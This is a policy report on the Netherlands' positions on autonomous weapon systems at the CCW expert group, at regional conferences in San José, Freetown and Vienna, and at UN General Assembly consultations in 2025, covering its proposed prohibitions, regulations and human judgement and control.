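# The Netherlands at conferences and UN consultations on autonomous weapons, 2023–2025

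## What does the Netherlands want done about autonomous weapons?

The Dutch government wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapon systems (AWS) and regulates the others. An AWS is a weapon that, once activated, selects a target and applies force to it without further human intervention. UN documents often use a narrower term, "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). States have been discussing since 2014 whether such weapons need their own rules, and a Dutch ambassador chaired the main talks from 2024.

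Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to deal with weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It consists of a general framework and, so far, five protocols on particular weapons and their effects, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Rules on autonomous weapons could become a sixth protocol. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing given in New York in May 2025, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva, Robert in den Bosch, said the convention has 128 parties and stressed that they include all the major military powers.

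In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, which began work the following year. Despite its name, it is a meeting of government delegations, and states outside the treaty can attend as observers. The group decides by consensus, so a single delegation can block a text that all the others accept. Its most recent mandate, in the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2023), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to report in 2026. "Instrument" could mean a binding protocol or something weaker, such as a political declaration. The parties at the meeting that agreed this mandate could not reach consensus even to confirm their own rules of procedure. According to Nieuws.nl's *Landen gaan werken aan regels voor autonome wapens* (2026), 128 countries agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to spend two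 more years working on international rules.

The CCW's consensus rule led some participants to look for another forum. In their *Letter of 17 June 2022 to the House of Representatives*, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers at the time, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), noted that a growing number of states and civil society organisations wanted to move the subject out of the CCW, as had happened with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. From 2023, several governments hosted conferences on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, and the UN General Assembly took up the subject on Austria's initiative. This report covers four of these meetings.

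| Date | Place | Host |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 February 2023 | San José | Costa Rica |
| April 2024 | Freetown | Sierra Leone |
| April 2024 | Vienna | Austria |
| May 2025 | New York | United Nations (General Assembly consultations) |

### From "fully autonomous" to "unlawful"

Dutch policy rests on the ministers' letter of June 2022, which replied to two official advisory bodies, one on international affairs (AIV) and one on international law (CAVV). In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), they urged the government to pursue a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons, which select and engage targets without human involvement, and to seek rules for "semi-autonomous" ones, which people would have to keep under "meaningful human control".

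Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote that the government adopted the call for a ban in full. This was a change, because by their own account the Netherlands had long been among the countries that wanted existing law clarified but would not yet support a ban or new obligations.

However, the ministers did not keep the advisers' dividing line. States disagreed about where full autonomy begins, and the ministers feared that too broad a definition would cover systems on which Dutch defence already relies. They named the Goalkeeper, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships against incoming missiles, and the Patriot air-defence system. Too narrow a definition would leave a ban with no practical effect. So the government wanted states to explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be developed and used in accordance with international law, particularly international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs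 conduct in armed conflict, and to regulate those that can. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach.

The choice of test affects how much a ban would cover. The advisers reasoned that a fully autonomous weapon is unlawful as such because it cannot apply the rules of IHL by itself. Under the government's test, the lawfulness of a weapon that strikes without human involvement after activation depends on what it can do, how predictable it is and where a commander intends to use it.

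The Netherlands presented the two-tier approach in Geneva together with Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Their *Working paper* (2022) proposed to outlaw lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and to regulate other weapons with autonomous features. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI judged that in 2022 most states could agree on a two-tiered approach as one possible way forward, although they still differed on whether new binding law was necessary.

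The Dutch government has been clearer about legal form than the joint paper, which refers to commitments without saying whether they would be legally binding. In den Bosch told the expert group in May 2023 that the Netherlands supports a legally binding document (*Opening statement 2nd session of the GGE LAWS 2023, Geneva*). The government prefers a new CCW protocol, mainly because the militarily important states are already parties to that treaty.

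One reservation in the 2022 letter is in some tension with these positions. The ministers wanted the Dutch armed forces and their allies to remain free to research fully autonomous weapons that an adversary might deploy, even ones incompatible with international law, so that they would know what they might face. The government also wants a ban to cover weapons that cannot lawfully be developed, but it has not specified where permitted research would end and prohibited development would begin.

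### What would be banned, and what regulated

The Netherlands set out its position in most detail in its *Submission in accordance with resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons systems*, dated 26 April 2024, which it sent after the General Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views. The submission starts from the general characterisation of an AWS given at the beginning of this section. The government means this characterisation to be neutral, so calling a weapon autonomous does not imply that it is unlawful. Under a supplementary rule, a weapon that needs some human input after activation still counts as an AWS if that input is "merely nominal".

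For the prohibited tier the government suggests three categories:

- AWS built to attack civilians or civilian property;
- AWS that are indiscriminate by their nature, or that inflict needless injury or suffering;
- AWS whose design leaves people unable to reasonably predict and control their effects in the circumstances of use.

IHL already forbids attacks on civilians and the use of inherently indiscriminate weapons, whatever their degree of autonomy, so the clause on prediction and control would add the most to existing law. As an example of what this clause might cover, the government mentions a weapon that can change its own task, goal or rules of engagement without human approval. It regards such a weapon as inherently unpredictable and outside any responsible chain of command. The government says only that the categories "could include" these weapons, which makes the list an opening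 proposal rather than a set of final demands.

All other autonomous weapons would be regulated. The Kingdom of the Netherlands rejects a single set of measures for all of them, because the measures needed depend on the weapon, the surroundings and the people using it. Possible measures include limits on the types and number of targets and on the area and duration of an attack, human awareness of the situation in the area, an intuitive interface between operator and machine, extensive testing, legal review, and training for everyone who works with the system. For example, according to the 2022 letter, defending against a missile approaching over the open sea calls for different restrictions and a different degree of human control than a chaotic fight in a densely populated area.

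Legal review means checking a new weapon against international law before the armed forces use it, as Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. A Dutch advisory committee conducts these reviews and publishes its advice, though it may leave out commercially or operationally sensitive material. The government encourages other states to share their results, but in 2022 it rejected its advisers' proposal to make disclosure compulsory.

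A hypothetical loitering drone, which circles over an area until it finds something to strike, shows how the scheme sorts weapons. Its crew sets it to attack only self-propelled guns, inside a square of ten by ten kilometres, for thirty minutes, and nobody intervenes after launch. The drone is an AWS because it selects and strikes targets by itself. None of the proposed bans applies as long as the crew can reasonably predict and control its effects. The limits on target, area and time are the kind of measures the government has in mind for regulated weapons, but settings that are adequate over an empty stretch of front could be unlawful over a town.

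The same drone could also be able to change its own assignment. If it found no guns, it could then attack trucks instead, or leave its square, without human approval. The government singles out this ability as a candidate for prohibition. That particular ground for a ban would disappear if a person had to approve any such change.

Finally, suppose that the original drone, with its fixed task, reports each target to an operator, who presses "confirm". If the operator can see the target, has time to assess it and is free to refuse, they are taking part in the decision, and the drone is arguably not an AWS in the Dutch sense. If the operator approves every request within a second, with nothing to base a judgement on, their input is only nominal and the drone is still an AWS. That does not make it illegal, but an army cannot avoid the rules on AWS just by adding a confirm button. Most real arrangements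 will fall between these two cases, and the Dutch text sets no minimum time or required information for distinguishing nominal from genuine input.

### Who answers for an unlawful attack

The Netherlands mostly relies on existing law to assign responsibility. A state is responsible for the unlawful actions of the autonomous weapons it uses. People and companies involved at any stage of a weapon's life, which can include its design, may face civil claims or criminal prosecution under national law. The International Criminal Court can prosecute international crimes when national courts do not.

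The advisers had raised the bolder possibility of strict state responsibility, under which a state would answer for damage even if it had taken every reasonable care, for instance after a technical failure. Hoekstra and Ollongren replied that existing law on state responsibility contains no such rule in this context, and promised to explore the options. The idea does not appear in the Dutch submission two years later. This leaves a gap for accidents in which nobody is clearly at fault, a case that worries many critics of these weapons.

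The government also holds that human rights law generally continues to apply during armed conflict, and that this law restricts force in law enforcement more tightly than IHL restricts force in combat. An autonomous weapon that is lawful on a battlefield could therefore be unlawful for police to use. The expert group had not discussed this in any detail by April 2024. The Netherlands asked states to address it in "relevant international fora" but did not propose a rule.

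### Why "human judgement and control"

Many states and campaigners want a treaty to require "meaningful human control" over weapons, but Dutch officials now usually say "human judgement and control". The ministers explained their reluctance to use the first term in April 2023, after a member of parliament asked what they had done to build international agreement on meaningful human control. They answered that states had not agreed on what the term means (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2023). The government's core aim, they wrote, was to preserve human judgement in the use of these weapons, so that their use stays within international law.

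The emphasis on judgement rests on a legal argument. IHL requires those who plan, authorise or carry out an attack to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and to take precautions to spare civilians. These duties fall on people and require decisions about a particular situation. In the 2022 letter, the ministers therefore treated human control as a way to retain human judgement. They declined to endorse a fixed definition of meaningful human control because the degree required varies by situation.

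The Netherlands still uses the older term. The same letter calls meaningful human control the "basic premise" of Dutch policy within NATO, and the ministers accepted their advisers' recommendation to keep it as a basis for regulation. The newer phrase is no more exact. The 2024 submission speaks of "a certain level" of human judgement and control without specifying the level, so the objection that states have not agreed on a meaning applies here too. The newer phrase's advantage is probably diplomatic. In his May 2023 statement, In den Bosch asked delegations to "look beyond the labels of terminology" and presented human judgement and control as an area of emerging broad consensus.

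### Speaking for the Netherlands, speaking for the group

In den Bosch made that appeal "in my national capacity", when a Brazilian ambassador, Flavio Soares Damico, chaired the GGE. It was a national statement, so it gave the Dutch government's own position. In a chair's statement, the chair speaks on behalf of the group, reporting where delegations agree and differ and trying to bring them to a common text, so the statement is not evidence of what the chair's own country wants.

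In den Bosch supported a legally binding document when speaking for the Netherlands in 2023. Two years later in New York, speaking as chair rather than for the Netherlands, In den Bosch said that calls for a legally binding instrument went beyond the group's mandate, although Dutch policy had not changed.

In den Bosch became chair in the winter of 2023–2024. In mid-November 2023 the CCW parties still planned to give the post to a representative of the Eastern European Group, a UN regional group that does not include the Netherlands. But in *GGE LAWS Briefing UN Disarmament Commission*, In den Bosch said that as chair he had sent delegations a timetable and guiding questions before the session of 4–8 March 2024. The Costa Rica conference therefore took place before he became chair, and the meetings in Freetown, Vienna and New York took place while he was chair.

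Dutch officials themselves have not always kept the roles apart. The government's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025), a letter to parliament, names the Netherlands, not the ambassador, as chair for 2024–2026. In *UNGA 1C80*, a national statement to a General Assembly committee in 2025, In den Bosch set out the Dutch view that new measures are needed where existing law falls short, then commended the CCW parties on behalf of the Netherlands "as Chair of the GGE".

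## What part did the Netherlands play at the conferences in Costa Rica, Freetown and Vienna?

The Netherlands was an observer in Costa Rica and helped run a panel in Vienna. It adopted neither of the regional declarations from Costa Rica and Freetown, and the available accounts of the Freetown meeting mention no Dutch official. The only substantial Dutch speech on record is the one In den Bosch gave in Vienna as chair of the GGE.

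### Costa Rica, February 2023

The Netherlands sent officials as observers to the first regional meeting of governments on autonomous weapons, which the Costa Rican government and a local non-governmental organisation, FUNPADEM, held near San José on 23 and 24 February 2023. Most countries of Latin America and the Caribbean took part. *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, a Just Security article by Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of the campaign group Human Rights Watch, lists 13 observer countries: the Netherlands, Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. In Geneva, Russia and the United States had both resisted a treaty, so observing the conference did not commit a government to anything.

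The meeting ended with the Belén Communiqué, named after the place outside the capital where the delegates met. The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* (2023) says 33 states adopted it, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts 32 and notes that the Ibero-American summit endorsed the text a month later. According to Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward*, 33 states issued the communiqué but only 29 from the region took part in the conference, which suggests that a few joined without attending. All these accounts describe the states as Latin American and Caribbean. The Netherlands did not adopt the communiqué.

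Dutch ministers mentioned the San José conference in written answers to parliament on 11 April 2023 (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2023)). A member of parliament had asked what they were doing to bring about an international ban. They replied that the Netherlands takes an active part in conferences on autonomous weapons to bring countries closer together, and gave San José as an example. They did not say who had gone or whether anyone had spoken, and they did not mention the communiqué.

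Observers could speak, and the Philippines did. Its Department of Foreign Affairs published the speech as *Costa Rica Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact*. No published Dutch speech is known, so the claim that the Netherlands participated actively is supported only by the ministers' own statements.

On legal form, the communiqué was fairly close to Dutch policy. The states in the region agreed to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument". The Netherlands also wanted a binding text, but differed on the pace. In his statement to the GGE that May, In den Bosch accepted that some parties to the CCW might not be ready for a treaty, and he backed a proposal that the group should first continue its work and develop a single set of measures. He asked the delegations that wanted more to come along "for at least as far as the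 journey will take us this year".

Both positions also combined prohibitions with regulations. In their call for a treaty, the Latin American and Caribbean states did not specify which weapons they wanted to prohibit, but they argued from a wider range of principles than the Dutch government, whose test was compliance with international law. They thought it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control" and also invoked human rights law, the UN Charter and the Martens Clause, a provision of IHL that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

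These starting points could lead to different bans. The ICRC, many states and the campaigners want a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. IHL allows attacks on enemy soldiers, so a ban on using autonomous weapons against them would need a further justification, such as human dignity or public conscience. The Dutch government's list of possible prohibitions includes weapons designed to attack civilians, but not weapons designed to attack people in general.

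The communiqué left the choice of forum open. The states behind it wanted to address the subject under the CCW and in "other multilateral fora", and at the conference Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago welcomed action in the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council. The campaign organisation Article 36 argued in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* that the communiqué made political work outside the CCW normal. The communiqué also brought in Caribbean states that are not represented in the CCW. In April, seven weeks after some thirty states had declined to limit themselves to the CCW, the Dutch ministers, who wanted a CCW protocol, told parliament that support for negotiating elsewhere was limited.

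A week before the San José conference, the Netherlands had hosted a much larger meeting in The Hague, the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which it organised with South Korea. The summit dealt with military AI in general and closed with a "call to action" that 57 countries had endorsed by March. In Just Security, Docherty and Wareham compared the call unfavourably with the Belén Communiqué because it did not address the need for new international law. They also thought it could encourage more investment in autonomous weapons.

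The member of parliament also asked the ministers why the summit had not produced a political commitment to a ban. They answered that they had chosen a broad approach to raise the subject on the political agenda and contribute to stronger regulation in time. They considered the call compatible with Dutch efforts to obtain a ban in Geneva. That is a reasonable defence, since the call and the proposed ban dealt with different things. Still, someone who knew only the Dutch call would not have guessed that the government wanted a ban. In a joint statement to the GGE that May, 52 states (2023) acknowledged "productive discussions" at both meetings, rather than treating them as rivals.

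### Freetown, April 2024

In the autumn of 2023, before the next of these conferences, the Netherlands went outside the CCW and helped to put forward the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The UN library's entry for the draft, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, lists 27 sponsors, including the Netherlands and the hosts of all three conferences, Costa Rica, Sierra Leone and Austria. The Assembly adopted the resolution in December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024). The resolution called for the UN report to which the Dutch submission of April 2024 contributed, but did not open negotiations.

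Sierra Leone then hosted a conference in Freetown on 17 and 18 April 2024 for the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). It was the first African meeting on autonomous weapons, according to *ECOWAS states adopt Freetown Communiqué* by Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty. President Julius Maada Bio opened the conference by calling for a legally binding instrument.

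The outcome was again a regional text, ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024). In it, "representatives of ECOWAS Member States" committed to support the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with specific prohibitions and regulations, to cooperate in the region to advance common positions, and to talk with international organisations, civil society and academics. They also endorsed continued work towards a single regional position.

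The West African governments had their own security reasons for wanting a treaty. Their region had suffered armed conflict, terrorism and internal disturbances, which they said poor international regulation of the arms trade had made worse. They worried that autonomous weapons would become easy to copy and then reach criminal networks, terrorists and other armed groups. The Kingdom of the Netherlands did not mention proliferation in its submission to the UN, dated eight days later. It acknowledged humanitarian, ethical and security risks, but wanted the international discussion to focus primarily on how the law applies.

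The two texts are otherwise compatible. Both favour a binding instrument that prohibits some weapons and regulates others, although the West African states, like those in Costa Rica, put meaningful human control at the centre and asked for urgent negotiations. Their commitments do not name a forum, so either a new CCW protocol or a treaty negotiated in the General Assembly would formally satisfy them.

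It is unclear whether anyone represented the Netherlands in Freetown. The communiqué does not list observers. Article 36, whose director spoke at the conference, describes the participants only in general terms in *Sierra Leone Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect*, as government officials, heads of multilateral and regional institutions, civil society organisations and other experts. Neither this account nor the one by Stop Killer Robots mentions the Netherlands, but a Dutch diplomat could have attended, since neither gives a full list of participants. When In den Bosch praised the Freetown meeting in Vienna twelve days later, he did not say that he or any other Dutch official had attended it.

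The communiqué is clearer evidence because only ECOWAS member states issued it. Even if a Dutch observer attended, they would have had no part in adopting it.

### Vienna, April 2024

On 29 and 30 April 2024, the Austrian foreign ministry hosted a global conference in Vienna with more than 1,000 participants, including delegates from 144 states. Austria (2024) called it the largest gathering so far on autonomous weapons. Foreign minister Alexander Schallenberg told the participants that this was "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", meaning that governments still had a chance to set rules before the weapons spread.

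Eline Bötger, a senior policy officer for security policy at the Dutch foreign ministry, moderated the first expert panel in Vienna with an Austrian colleague, Georg-Wilhelm Gallhofer. The panel was titled "Emerging technologies, AWS and the (future) shape of conflict". According to the provisional programme, Vienna Conference's *Humanity at the Crossroads* (2024), it was meant to provide background for the rest of the conference and to cover where the technology was going, how autonomous weapons relate to military AI and large-scale data processing, and what autonomy means for international security.

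The five panellists were a UN disarmament official, a defence analyst, the head of Amnesty International, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, and an Asia specialist from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They gave presentations and then took moderated questions. Bötger's role as moderator shows that the Netherlands cooperated with the Austrian organisers, but a moderator does not present her government's position.

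Austria seems to have shared the panels out among governments that had already organised meetings, so the choice of a Dutch moderator was probably deliberate. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) lists two moderators for each of the four panels, an Austrian and an official from another country. The other three countries were Sierra Leone, the Philippines and Costa Rica, which had all hosted regional conferences on autonomous weapons. The Netherlands had hosted REAIM, and its panel was the one that covered military AI more broadly.

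### In den Bosch's speech in Vienna

The other documented Dutch contribution came on the second day, when in den Bosch spoke as chair of the GGE. In *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, he thanked Austria for the chance to speak "in my capacity as Chair".

In den Bosch's speech is probably also the only one that a Dutch representative gave in the session for statements. The list kept by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that collects conference documents, has one entry for "Netherlands (Mr.)" and none for the chair of the GGE. In den Bosch said he was looking back on "the past day and a half", which matches the Vienna Conference programme, where the opening was on the morning of the 29th and the statements were on the afternoon of the 30th. If the entry is his speech, as seems likely, the Netherlands gave no national statement in Vienna. Its national position at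 the time is in the submission to the UN, which it had completed three days before the conference.

In den Bosch said that the meetings outside Geneva had been "of immense value to the discussion", and named those in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, as well as the Dutch summit on military AI. He said they had allowed governments to share knowledge and find common positions, and he was sure that Vienna would not be the last. But he valued them mainly as preparation for his own group, the GGE, where he hoped they would stimulate work on a "meaningful normative framework". That phrase can mean a treaty or something weaker, and unlike the states in San José and Freetown, he did not call for a treaty.

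He then reported on the group's March session, where delegations had discussed definitions, law and risks. Most wanted to agree on which kinds of risk they meant (humanitarian, ethical, geopolitical or technical, for instance) before discussing how to reduce them.

In den Bosch described three views on definitions. Some delegations insisted on a precise definition of LAWS, others thought a general characterisation was enough for progress, and a third group believed that prohibitions and regulations could be discussed without either. Many participants argued that the GGE could not reach its goal without at least a basic shared understanding of the weapons it might ban or regulate. He agreed that one was worth developing. His view is close to Dutch policy, which leaves more detailed definitions to the particular prohibitions, but any chair has practical reasons to want delegates to talk about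 the same thing.

On IHL, he sorted the discussion into three "boxes":

1. how existing IHL applies to these weapons;
2. which practical measures would ensure that their use complies with it;
3. whether, in view of the answers, any new law is necessary.

For example, when discussing the duty to take precautions in attack, states would first have to agree on what it requires of a commander who launches a weapon that will choose its target an hour later. They could then discuss measures such as a time limit or a way to call the weapon back. Only then would they consider whether the existing duty and these measures are enough or whether a treaty should set a new rule.

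The order matters because delegations disagreed about the third box: some considered current IHL sufficient, while others wanted new rules. Under this scheme, a government that opposes a treaty can take part in the first two discussions without conceding anything on the third, which helps a chair who needs consensus. The drawback is that the scheme treats the need for new law as an open question, when the states in San José and Freetown and the Dutch government had already concluded that it was needed.

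The timetable was also slower than many at the conference wanted. The GGE would hold informal consultations on definitions and IHL in May and June, and meet formally again from 26 to 30 August. Its mandate was to finish as soon as possible, preferably before the end of 2025, and to report to the CCW's review conference in 2026. Austria, following an appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC, wanted states to conclude a treaty by 2026. Even if the GGE kept to its schedule, it would have produced only the elements of an instrument by then. In den Bosch admitted that "we can't work miracles", but he thought tangible progress was possible, partly because the important actors were taking part in the group.

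### The Austrian chair's summary

Austria chaired the conference as host. At the end, the Austrian disarmament director, Alexander Kmentt, read out the chair's summary, as his colleague Andreas Bilgeri reported in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). The summary affirmed a "strong commitment to work with urgency" for an international legal instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* (2024) also quotes its statement that "human control must prevail in the use of force" and its description of targeting people as "a most pressing ethical issue".

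According to *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (Klare, 2024), the summary also reported a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach. In Austria's wording, states should prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international law "or that are ethically unacceptable", and regulate the others. The Dutch position includes the first ground for prohibition but not the second. The second could add a ban on autonomous weapons that select and engage people in a way that violates human dignity. Austria wants such a ban in addition to the one it proposes for weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control.

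Austria wrote the text before asking states to support it. Those attending could associate themselves with its "key points", and Austria would send the summary to the UN Secretary-General for his report (Article 36's *Vienna Conference*). Endorsing a host's document is much weaker than adopting a negotiated declaration, so the "strong commitment" cannot count as a promise by all 144 states. Neither Article 36 nor Austria lists the governments that endorsed the key points, and it is therefore unclear whether the Netherlands did.

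The speeches in Vienna also show less agreement than the summary's wording might suggest. Klare found that most states supported negotiations on a treaty, and that participants generally preferred to hold them outside the CCW. But Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that still considered the CCW the most appropriate forum. Klare did not name the Netherlands in either group. His lists are only examples, but the omission would make sense if the only Dutch speaker in that session was representing the GGE.

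A United Nations (2024) document on the GGE's 2024 work in Geneva under In den Bosch cites the results of both April conferences, the Freetown Communiqué and the Austrian summary, in footnotes. It also records that a number of delegations called for a sixth protocol to the CCW, which was the Dutch government's preferred outcome too.

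## What did Dutch representatives say at the UN consultations in New York?

In New York in May 2025, In den Bosch, as chair, briefed governments on the GGE's draft text, including some that had no seat in Geneva. That briefing is public. A Dutch delegate also spoke for the Netherlands in three of the later sessions, but there is no known text or transcript of those statements, so their content remains unknown.

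### Why the General Assembly met

The United Nations General Assembly called the meeting in resolution 79/62 of 2 December 2024. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), 166 states voted for the resolution, Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and 15 abstained. The resolution provided for two days of "open informal consultations" on the Secretary-General's autonomous weapons report, to which the Netherlands had contributed its 2024 submission.

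All UN members, observer states, international organisations, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and companies could take part in the consultations. Officials from 96 countries attended on 12 and 13 May, including at least two dozen countries that had not joined the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states* describes the meeting as the first international one at the UN in New York specifically on autonomous weapons.

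To avoid setting up a rival to the GGE, the Assembly wanted the consultations to take place "in full complementarity with" the group's work and, if possible, after one of its sessions. They were to cover subjects that the group had not discussed in detail. The Assembly also invited the group's chair to report on progress and explain how the work in Geneva related to its own. It did not ask the participants to negotiate or adopt a text.

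In *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS*, an editorial for Reaching Critical Will, Ray Acheson (2025) reports that Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States objected to any "parallel" work on autonomous weapons, but that most participants saw the consultations as a complement to the GGE.

### The mandate and the deadline

In den Bosch began by reading out the group's mandate, which he called "a carefully crafted formula". The mandate itself requires the group to decide by consensus, take account of the existing CCW protocols and of proposals from the parties, and bring in legal, military and technological expertise. It was the group's first three-year mandate, which he said let the group concentrate on a tangible result.

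The General Assembly had repeated in its resolution the parties' wish that the GGE finish before the end of 2025, but that date was already doubtful. The group had only one session left that year, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists for 1–5 September. In den Bosch told the meeting that two more sessions could follow in 2026 "if necessary".

UN Secretary-General Guterres wanted more than the mandate allowed. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*, his video message for the opening of the consultations, he repeated his call for states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026, a call that In den Bosch mentioned as a sign of urgency.

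### What was in the rolling text

The GGE was working from a "rolling text", a draft that In den Bosch revised after each formal session. He described it to the meeting as his "best guess" at what a set of elements could look like. Delegates from Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland helped him as "friends of the chair" by collecting input from other delegations and from capitals. A new version went out to the CCW parties on the day he spoke. It had five parts, which the group calls boxes:

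1. a working characterisation of LAWS;
2. the application of IHL;
3. prohibitions and regulations;
4. further measures;
5. responsibility and accountability.

The first box has to define the weapons that the rest of the text covers. Before the GGE's March session, Article 36 (2025) commented on the wording at the time, which covered weapons that find or choose a target and attack it "without intervention by a human user". The organisation thought this broadly right but objected to describing the weapon as "an integrated combination", because a reader could take that to mean a single physical unit. The rules might then not cover a system with its sensors on a drone, its software on a distant server and its missiles on a truck.

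In New York, In den Bosch said that the characterisation had changed considerably between versions. He named three disputes: whether to include existing defensive systems, what role a human operator must play, and whether to separate lethal from non-lethal weapons. The first mattered to the Dutch government, which had worried in 2022 that a broad definition would cover its own air and missile defences. As chair, he took no side. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), he issued a revision of the first box on 3 September and further suggestions on 4 September.

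He said less about the prohibitions. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the November 2024 version already contained several, including one on using LAWS without sufficient human control. A later draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) of 18 December, has a provision similar to the Dutch reservation of 2022 about researching unlawful weapons. It would allow states to keep or acquire LAWS that cannot comply with IHL only for training and developing countermeasures, and only in the smallest quantity necessary. This is narrower than the Dutch ministers had asked for, because they wanted freedom to research such weapons and did not mention a limit on quantity.

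### Taking the weapon out of its box

In the part of the briefing closest to Dutch policy, on human control, In den Bosch asked whether people must always control a weapon directly or whether indirect control can be enough. He gave the example of an operator whose only act is to take the device out of its box before use. He said this would "probably not" count as human intervention, but he left open where to draw the line and how to describe it.

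The example rules out the weakest reading of the requirement, under which unpacking or switching on a weapon would count as human control. Somebody has to do that with any weapon, so the requirement would exclude nothing. Requiring direct control of the weapon throughout an attack would, by definition, exclude every AWS. A workable rule has to lie between the two, and much of it will concern what people know and decide before they launch the weapon. The Dutch test for "merely nominal" input does not address this, because it deals with what an operator does after activation.

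In den Bosch observed that most delegations thought the necessary level of control depended on the context. He said he had therefore proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the May version. However, Digital Watch and Article 36 both quote the earlier text as already containing "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Compared with that wording, the May phrase only reversed the order of the nouns.

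The new order matches the Dutch government's own term, "human judgement and control", but this is only weak evidence that he was promoting a national preference. In 2023 he had already described human judgement and control as an area of emerging consensus, and a chair is expected to look for such areas. But the Netherlands also contributed to the debate as a state while its ambassador was drafting the text. In 2025 it submitted a working paper on the "human element" to the GGE with ten other European countries, according to Reaching Critical Will's list.

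Delegations were still debating what the phrase meant when the GGE met again in September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

About two weeks after the New York meeting, Human Rights Watch (2025) raised one of the more detailed objections, in online consultations on the new draft and a background paper by the chair. It accepted that human control need not be absolute. It inferred from the chair's paper that a "kill switch", which lets an operator stop the weapon, was an example of direct control, and limits set in advance an example of indirect control. A kill switch is useful only if the operator has time to use it. The usefulness of limits set in advance depends on their quality and on how long before the attack someone sets them. A commander who sets them well beforehand cannot yet know whether the civilian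 harm will be excessive under IHL.

Human Rights Watch also doubted that context should determine how much control is enough. States repeatedly used cluster munitions in cities and towns, although defenders of these weapons had said they would be safe against tanks in a desert. The organisation therefore wanted the level of human control to determine where an army may use a weapon. This is a serious challenge to both the Dutch approach and the chair's phrase, since both allow looser control in emptier places. But it does not show that a single standard would work better, because an army that ignores a limit on where it may use a weapon could also ignore a uniform rule.

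### Limits on targets, time and area

In den Bosch then discussed measures that might keep a lawful AWS within the law. The draft referred to limits on the types of targets and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation. As examples, he said that states could require a weapon to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, cap the number of engagements it may undertake on its own, and ensure that it cannot change its mission parameters without human judgement and control.

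The hypothetical drone described earlier, which hunts self-propelled guns inside a ten-kilometre square for thirty minutes, already has limits on target, area and time. Under these examples, it might also have to disable itself after the thirty minutes, and to stop after two strikes even if it detected a third gun.

Most of this resembles the Dutch list of possible regulations. The example about mission parameters differs in form. The Dutch government had suggested that a weapon able to change its own task without approval could be prohibited, while In den Bosch presented the same concern to the meeting as a safeguard. In practice the two versions could rule out much the same weapons, but a prohibition would leave an army less room to argue that it had managed the risk in some other way.

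Further measures under consideration included steps against certain kinds of bias, such as bias in the data a targeting system relies on, and regular reviews of weapons and modifications to them. Under the fifth box, on accountability, there should be a traceable chain of human command and control, and humans should remain responsible "at all times" for decisions about LAWS.

### Who should join, and what the group leaves out

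In den Bosch encouraged states outside the CCW to attend the GGE as observers "or even better", to join the treaty. The General Assembly had encouraged the same in its resolution. Only parties to the treaty can adopt or block the group's outcome. Australia noted that Singapore and Trinidad and Tobago had recently joined. It was speaking for 21 states, not including the Netherlands, that favoured keeping the work in the GGE (Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025)).

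He also acknowledged that meetings elsewhere, including this one, had raised topics that his group, the GGE, did not discuss or did not discuss in detail. He attributed these gaps to the group's narrow mandate, the urgency of its task and the small number of meeting days. He ended by arguing that slow agreement among the major military states was better than a quick result without them.

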